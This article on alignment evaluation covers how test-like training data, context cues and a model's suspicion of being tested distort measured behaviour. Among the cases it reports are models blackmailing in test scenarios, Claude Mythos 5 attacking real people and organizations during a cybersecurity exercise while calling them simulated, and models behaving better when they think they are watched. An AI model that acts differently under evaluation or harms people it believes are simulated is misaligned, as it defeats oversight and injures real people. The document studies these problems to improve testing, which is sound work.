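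The more obvious explanation is that the test-like data taught good behavior that depended on features of the test, but the data may also have taught general good behavior for only some kinds of misbehavior. The audit also measured kinds that the scenarios didn't contain. A model could have learned a general reluctance to blackmail people without becoming less likely to flatter them, and the audit would then have missed a real improvement. Tests that keep the temptation to blackmail but change the setting would distinguish the two explanations.

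Anthropic's released models give some further evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on the test-like scenarios. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

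An evaluator should therefore ask whether a developer trained on anything resembling the test, and should give more weight to tests the developer never saw. Kutasov and colleagues similarly warn about their own work that training directly on test-like cases can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

### What an outside evaluator can do

Evaluators outside the developer often have no control model and no access to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues think such an evaluator is unlikely to guess the right cue and may find it impractical to search all the possibilities. But many of the cues found so far are fairly ordinary, such as a code template, a fishing trip or, for a model trained on bad security advice, a request to explain something to a complete beginner. An outside evaluator can repeat questions with known default rates in different formats, on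 different topics and for different kinds of user.

The tests should include agent tasks as well as conversations. *Conditional misalignment* cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who applied safety training to a model that had learned to cheat in its earlier training. Misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some agent tasks. Almost all of the safety training had used conversations, so the chat format may have become a cue for good behavior.

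A broad search can find large effects with only a few answers for each cue. Suppose the evaluator tries 50 cues and collects 20 answers for each, or 1,000 in total. If a cue produces misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, as the coding prompt did, the chance of seeing at least one in 20 answers is over 99%. If the rate is 0.41%, as it was after 10,000 benign examples, the chance is only 8%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 730 answers for each cue, or 36,500 in total. A sensible plan is to test many cues with small samples, then collect more data on any cue that produces a misaligned answer. Each sample should cover several questions, because the fishing cue affected some questions far more than others.

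An evaluator who finds a cue can reverse its meaning and rephrase it without the developer's help. Other companies' models can serve as rough controls. If most of them react to the cue the same way, it probably has a meaning that language models in general pick up. If only the tested model reacts, a trained response is more likely, but models also differ in how they respond to context, and an unusual format might lead only one of them to infer that it is being tested. For some open-weight models, the evaluator can also test the version from before assistant fine-tuning, although it differs from the tested model in far more than one disposition.

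Evaluators with access to the model's weights can search for cues in a more directed way. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested whether a prompt brings back suppressed behavior more strongly when its activations are closer to those of the inoculation prompt. The results suggest that evaluators could use this similarity to choose which prompts to test. They would still need to know or guess the inoculation prompt, so the method works best when the developer discloses its training prompts but not its data.

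With these methods, an outside evaluator can establish that a behavior depends on a cue and estimate how often it occurs when the cue is present. If the cue is arbitrary and nothing else in the context explains the behavior, the evaluator can also conclude that the link is in the weights. Without a control model, the evaluator usually can't tell whether the link came from the developer's fine-tuning or from an association in the pretraining text. The developer would need to know which before trying to remove it.

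## Measuring values across contexts, including suspected tests

A search for cues can show where one model's behavior changes. To estimate what stays the same, an evaluator can test several models in the same contexts and work out how much of the variation in their scores comes from the model, how much from the context, and how much from particular combinations of the two.

### Splitting the variance

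Suppose model A tells customers the truth about refunds with log odds of 4 (98% of the time) under a customer-support prompt and 2 (88%) under a sales prompt. Model B's log odds are 2 (88%) and −2 (12%). The overall average is 1.5 in log odds. Model A averages 3 and model B averages 0, so each is 1.5 away from the overall average. The customer-support prompt also averages 3, and the sales prompt averages 0.

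If these effects simply added up, A would score 4.5 under the support prompt, but it scores 4. The difference of −0.5 is the interaction, the part of a score that the averages for the model and the context don't predict:

interaction = score − model's average − context's average + overall average

Averaging each effect's square over the four scores gives a variance of 2.25 for the model, 2.25 for the prompt and 0.25 for the interaction. The total variance is 4.75, so the model and the prompt each account for 47% and the interaction for 5%.

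When the model's share is large, differences between models persist from one context to the next. When the context's share is large, changing the context shifts all the models in the same direction. The interaction matters most for ranking models, because when it is large, a model can rank near the top in one context and near the bottom in another. An evaluator needs repeated answers for every combination of model and context, or random noise will look like interaction.

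The shares of variance depend on which contexts the evaluator chose. If the variance between models is 2 and the variance between contexts is 8, with no interaction, the model accounts for 20% of the total. If the evaluator drops the most extreme prompts and the context variance falls to 2, the model accounts for 50%, although the models have not changed. A report should therefore give the variances themselves and describe the contexts.

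The model's share of the variance also measures only how models differ from one another. Five models that were all honest in every context would have zero model variance, even if each had a strong general disposition toward honesty, so the evaluator should also report each model's average and worst-context scores.

The same variances indicate how many contexts a comparison needs. If an evaluator tested the same models on two random sets of k similar contexts, the expected correlation between the models' averages would be roughly:

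model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / k)

With a model variance of 2 and a model-by-context interaction variance of 4, the reliability of a model's average score is 0.33 for one context and 0.80 for eight. These figures apply only to contexts like the ones in the sample.

### Five models with five personas

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) used a variance split to look for dispositions that persist across prompts. Two models answer the same question without seeing the "constitution", a written list of criteria, and a third model judges which answer fits it better. A formula turns the judgments into a trust score for each model, giving more weight to judges that score well themselves.

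Chang and colleagues gave each of five models five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and had the 25 combinations judge one another on kindness. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in trust scores and the model for 21%. They take the 21% as a sign that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts.

That conclusion needs more support. They count the variance between the five models' averages as the model's share and assign everything else to the persona, so the 79% also contains the interaction and any noise. Chance alone would also produce some differences between the averages. Randomly shuffling the 25 scores among the models would give an average model's share of 4/24, or 17%.

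Whether 21% is good evidence of a difference between models therefore depends on how the other 79% divides between the persona and the interaction. If the persona accounted for 70% and the interaction for 9%, a standard analysis of variance would find a clear difference between models (F = 9.3, p < 0.001). If the persona accounted for 40% and the interaction for 39%, the same 21% could easily be due to chance (F = 2.2, p = 0.12).

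Chang and colleagues also scored the same five models, without the personas, on three sets of questions: one from the online forum AskReddit, one of dilemmas about AI risk, and one from volunteers' conversations with language models. The scores use the Elo scale from chess. The table gives each model's average over the three sets and how far its score on each set was from that average.

| Model | Average score | AskReddit | AI risk dilemmas | Volunteer conversations |
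|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1559 | +8 | −16 | +9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1509 | +21 | +29 | −49 |
| Grok 4 | 1507 | −39 | −14 | +52 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1445 | −26 | +23 | +3 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1438 | +40 | −5 | −35 |

The model accounts for 71% of the variance in these scores, the interaction between model and question set for 29%, and the question set alone for almost none. The interaction is visible in Grok 4, which ranks fourth on the AskReddit questions and second on the volunteers' conversations. Some of the contrast with the persona experiment comes from the scoring. EigenBench rates models relative to one another within each question set, so it can't detect a set that makes every model kinder. But a change of topic probably also affects models much less than an instruction to act as a corporate assistant.

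On a constitution about being loving, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1426 by default, 1579 with the constitution in its prompt and 1573 after fine-tuning on it. As with the beliefs that Wu and colleagues studied, the scores alone don't distinguish the prompted model from the fine-tuned one.

### The same choices in different tasks

Persona prompts are a severe test because they instruct a model to be someone else. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed only the task. They asked five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth, neutral condition, the models got only the question. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices.

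In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether each pair of contexts led to different choices. The choices differed by a statistically significant amount in 37% of these comparisons. The count for each model ranged from 15 of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

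To compare the effect with ordinary instability, the study also reworded the prompts and varied the sampling temperature (the randomness of the output) for Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, while rewording produced them in 10%. Varying the temperature produced them in 5%, about what chance alone would produce if the study used the usual 5% significance threshold. These figures count detectable differences and don't measure their size, but they show that robustness to paraphrase is weak evidence of robustness to a new task.

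A second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and changes to an AI's own values. The broad order of preferences was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between them. However, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest, though part of that gap may be noise, since the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates always differ somewhat. Rates in two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

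Some of these shifts would matter in a safety assessment. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts, so an evaluator who used only the neutral question would have missed this preference.

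Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a neutral prompt, one with no context, is itself a specific framing. In the country comparisons, all five models leaned more toward richer countries under the neutral prompt than on average across contexts. In the experiment on outcomes, only the Reddit context differed more from the others than the neutral prompt did. With no task specified, the models also reasoned in a formal, hedged style much like their style for school essays.

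Default behavior is hard to define because even a bare prompt with no evidence about the behavior under test may suggest an exam or an essay. Averaging over several wordings doesn't help if they all suggest the same kind of task, so an evaluator should measure the default in several plain settings and report the spread. The starting point of a dose-response curve should be measured the same way.

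Answer length is also part of the context. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) estimated five small models' value preferences from short decisions about everyday dilemmas, and then from the order of arguments in long answers. The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly. Preferences estimated from long answers also agreed poorly with each other when the number of arguments differed, so the measurement may be noisy.

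Forced choices may exaggerate some of these effects, because a slight leaning can reverse a choice between two close options. When Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write freely on 100 topics, the models' rankings on emotions and personality traits changed with the context, but the absolute differences between models were very small.

The shifts also don't establish that the models' preferences changed, because the study doesn't separate a change in preferences from a change in the model's prediction of what the user wants. The user will speak the words of a video script, for example, so a model's choice there might be based on what the user is likely to say. An evaluator could test this by adding the user's actual preference to the prompt in every context. If the differences between tasks then disappeared, in-context adaptation would be the likely explanation.

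### Adaptation that fits the situation

Some changes in behavior between contexts are correct. A doctor may withhold information when disclosing it would itself seriously harm the patient, but professional rules forbid a lawyer from knowingly misleading a court. If an evaluator measures how often a model discloses information, one that follows both rules will look inconsistent.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, avoid this problem by scoring whether a response follows the rule for its setting. They used 24 professional and regulatory documents to work out what honesty, autonomy and confidentiality require in medicine, law, finance and national security. They then gave 12 models 107 scenarios, ten times each. A panel of three language models scored whether the recommended action matched the rule fully, partly or not at all. The average score was 95.9%.

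Another 144 scenarios varied details that should not have changed the answer. Naming the profession made a difference of 1 percentage point, as did casting the model as an adviser rather than the decision-maker. Changing the consequences from serious to minor had a larger effect, lowering the average score from 93.7% to 83.4%, although the same professional rule applied in both cases.

Some of the failures behind this 10.3-point gap are much larger. On medical honesty, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% at high stakes and 8.8% at low stakes, because it often failed to disclose minor matters that the duty of candor still covered. On medical confidentiality, where the right answer was to keep the information private, 10 of the 12 models did worse at high stakes, with Gemma 3 27B falling from 92.5% to 30.0%. Both results fit a tendency to disclose more when the situation seems more serious.

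An average over all three values would partly hide that tendency, since it raises honesty scores and lowers confidentiality scores. The evaluator can find it by testing values that call for opposite actions, much as the kettle test uses both opposing and agreeing rules. But these results don't show where the tendency comes from. Training may have taught the models to speak up in serious cases, or they may have inferred from each scenario that someone wanted a warning. A control model would help distinguish these explanations.

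The scores also depend on the researchers' reading of the rules, which came mostly from British, American and international bodies. No professionals checked the scenarios. All three judge models were among the 12 tested, although they didn't know which model had written an answer. The gap between high and low stakes was similar when measured with each judge's scores alone, at 9.2 to 11.3 points. A 78.3-point gap on the confidentiality of national-security institutions disappeared in one judge's scores, so the researchers treat it only as an illustration.

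When no written rule exists, agreement among people can serve as the standard instead. *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026) turned statements from personality questionnaires into realistic scenarios with two possible courses of action, one supporting a trait such as empathy or assertiveness and the other opposing it. For each scenario, 10 people from a pool of 550 said which action they preferred. The researchers compared these choices with the advice of 25 models.

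The largest models matched people's judgment almost every time when all ten people agreed, but matched the majority in only about 80% to 85% of scenarios when agreement fell below 90%. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance. When the larger models disagreed with people, they tended to recommend openness about emotions at work rather than composure, and harmony in disputes rather than standing one's ground.

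The scenarios that divided people are more useful for finding dispositions. Where only 50% to 60% of people chose the same action, every model strongly favored one side, and different models favored different sides. A scenario with an obvious answer mainly tests whether a model can understand the situation. When the answer is open but models still differ consistently, their training is a more likely cause. The models might also differ in what they infer about the user, so the evaluator should check that each model's preference stays the same when the setting changes.

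Asking models about their dispositions is a poor substitute for these tests. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models often described themselves as low in impulsiveness but gave advice that leaned toward impulsiveness. In EigenBench, Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score for kindness but ranked sixth of eight models, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated itself lowest and ranked third.

### When the model suspects a test

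A variance split can't detect the effect of a feature that all the contexts share. One such feature is being part of an evaluation, which a model may notice. If it behaves better because it notices, its average rises in every context, and the improvement looks like a general disposition. GPT-5.5's perfect honesty in KnownLieBench could have arisen this way.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This figure doesn't measure how often the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that belief.

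Anthropic's own assessment of the model used a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activations reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treats the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier Claude models.

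These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post. In it, cheema argues that Anthropic's published assessment gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the audit's other results.

Suspecting a test could make a model behave better or worse. A model has a reason to be honest if it thinks someone is testing its honesty, but it may see less reason to avoid hurting the people around it if it thinks they are simulated.

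In the summer of 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, and in 9 of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). AISI's researchers examined the model's reasoning and found that it often concluded that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

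### Comparing answers with and without suspicion

The simplest method is to sort transcripts by whether the model mentioned a test, then compare how often it misbehaved in each group. The result can mislead because some scenarios arouse more suspicion than others.

Suppose an evaluator runs a crude scenario and a subtle one 100 times each. The model mentions a test in 80 runs of the crude scenario and 20 runs of the subtle one. It misbehaves in 5% of the crude runs and 25% of the subtle runs, whether or not it mentions a test, so suspicion makes no difference within either scenario. But when the evaluator pools the two scenarios, the misbehavior rate is 9% in runs where the model mentions a test and 21% in the others. The evaluator should therefore compare runs of the same scenario.

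Even then, something in the model's earlier steps may have caused both the suspicion and the behavior. There may also be too few unsuspicious runs to compare. If a model considers that it may be in a test in 96% of runs, 200 runs will include about 8 in which it doesn't. Finding no misbehavior in those 8 would be consistent with a true misbehavior rate of up to 31%. Collecting 100 unsuspicious runs would take about 2,500 runs.

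An experiment gives stronger evidence. The evaluator can take one scenario, remove a detail that suggests a test, such as an obviously fictional company name, and randomly assign the two versions to runs. Suppose removing the detail lowers the rate of suspicion from 96% to 56% and raises the rate of misbehavior from 2.4% to 6.4%. Misbehavior rose by 4 percentage points while suspicion fell by 40, so the model became an average of 4/0.40 = 10 percentage points more likely to misbehave in the runs where removing the detail prevented suspicion.

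If that effect is the same in all runs, the model misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 12% when it doesn't. The calculation assumes that the detail affects behavior only by changing whether the model suspects a test. The evaluator can check this by trying several unrelated details. If a new company name and a more natural file system give similar estimates, the assumption is more plausible.

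The evaluator can also tell the model that the situation is a test, or that it is real. But telling the model "this is not a test" may make it suspicious, so the evaluator should measure how much the model suspects a test under each message. An evaluator with access to the model's activations could try to steer it away from the idea of a test, but would need to check that the steering doesn't also change unrelated behavior.

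Running the same experiment on several models would address a dispute about the Mythos 5 incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found newer models behaved better, but they disagree on whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. If the newer models' advantage shrank as signs of a test disappeared, awareness would explain part of it. Better training would be the more likely cause if the advantage stayed the same while suspicion fell.

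### Why stated suspicion is an imperfect measure

A model may treat a situation as a test without writing this down, which is why Anthropic looked at internal activations as well as text. Unstated suspicion usually makes the effect of suspicion on behavior look smaller than it is. Suppose a model suspects a test in 60 of 100 runs but mentions this in only 30. It misbehaves in 2% of the runs where it is suspicious and 20% of the others. The 70 runs that don't mention a test include 30 suspicious ones, so their rate of misbehavior is about 12%. An evaluator who compares them with the runs that do mention a test would measure a difference of about 10 percentage points, when the real one is 18.

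Internal measurements also have errors. A tool may detect that the model is representing the idea of a test when the text merely resembles one, and a judge has to decide whether that idea influenced the model's choice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model can also mention a test without acting on that thought. Järviniemi and colleagues ran simulated versions of the incident and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A belief that nobody could get hurt therefore can't explain all of its behavior. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

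One recommendation is that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, a model could escape blame by giving a poor argument that its victims weren't real. An evaluator can still record the model's suspicion and test how it affects behavior, but shouldn't discard the run.

### What realistic test material can change

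More realistic material removes some of the clues that give a test away. EigenBench took most of its questions from a public forum and didn't show the judging criteria to the models that answered. Evaluators could build tests from real customer records (with personal details removed), include the irrelevant details found in ordinary work, and avoid making a temptation too easy to find. They can then measure whether models become less likely to suspect a test.

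Realism can't guarantee that a model will believe a situation is real. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 attacked some real people and still reasoned that they were simulated. Giving a model real access is also risky, and AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cybersecurity tests. Evaluators usually have to simulate anything dangerous, so the tests where misbehavior would matter most are often the hardest to make convincing.

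A model may sometimes suspect a test during ordinary use, so a test that arouses no suspicion isn't necessarily the right target either. The evaluator needs to know how often the model is suspicious in ordinary use. In the earlier example, the model misbehaves 2% of the time when it is suspicious and 12% when it isn't. A test that arouses suspicion in 96% of runs gives a misbehavior rate of 2.4%. If the model is suspicious in only 10% of otherwise similar real conversations, the expected rate there is 0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 12% = 11%. Developers could estimate the rate of suspicion in use by applying the internal measurements from their tests to a sample of real conversations.
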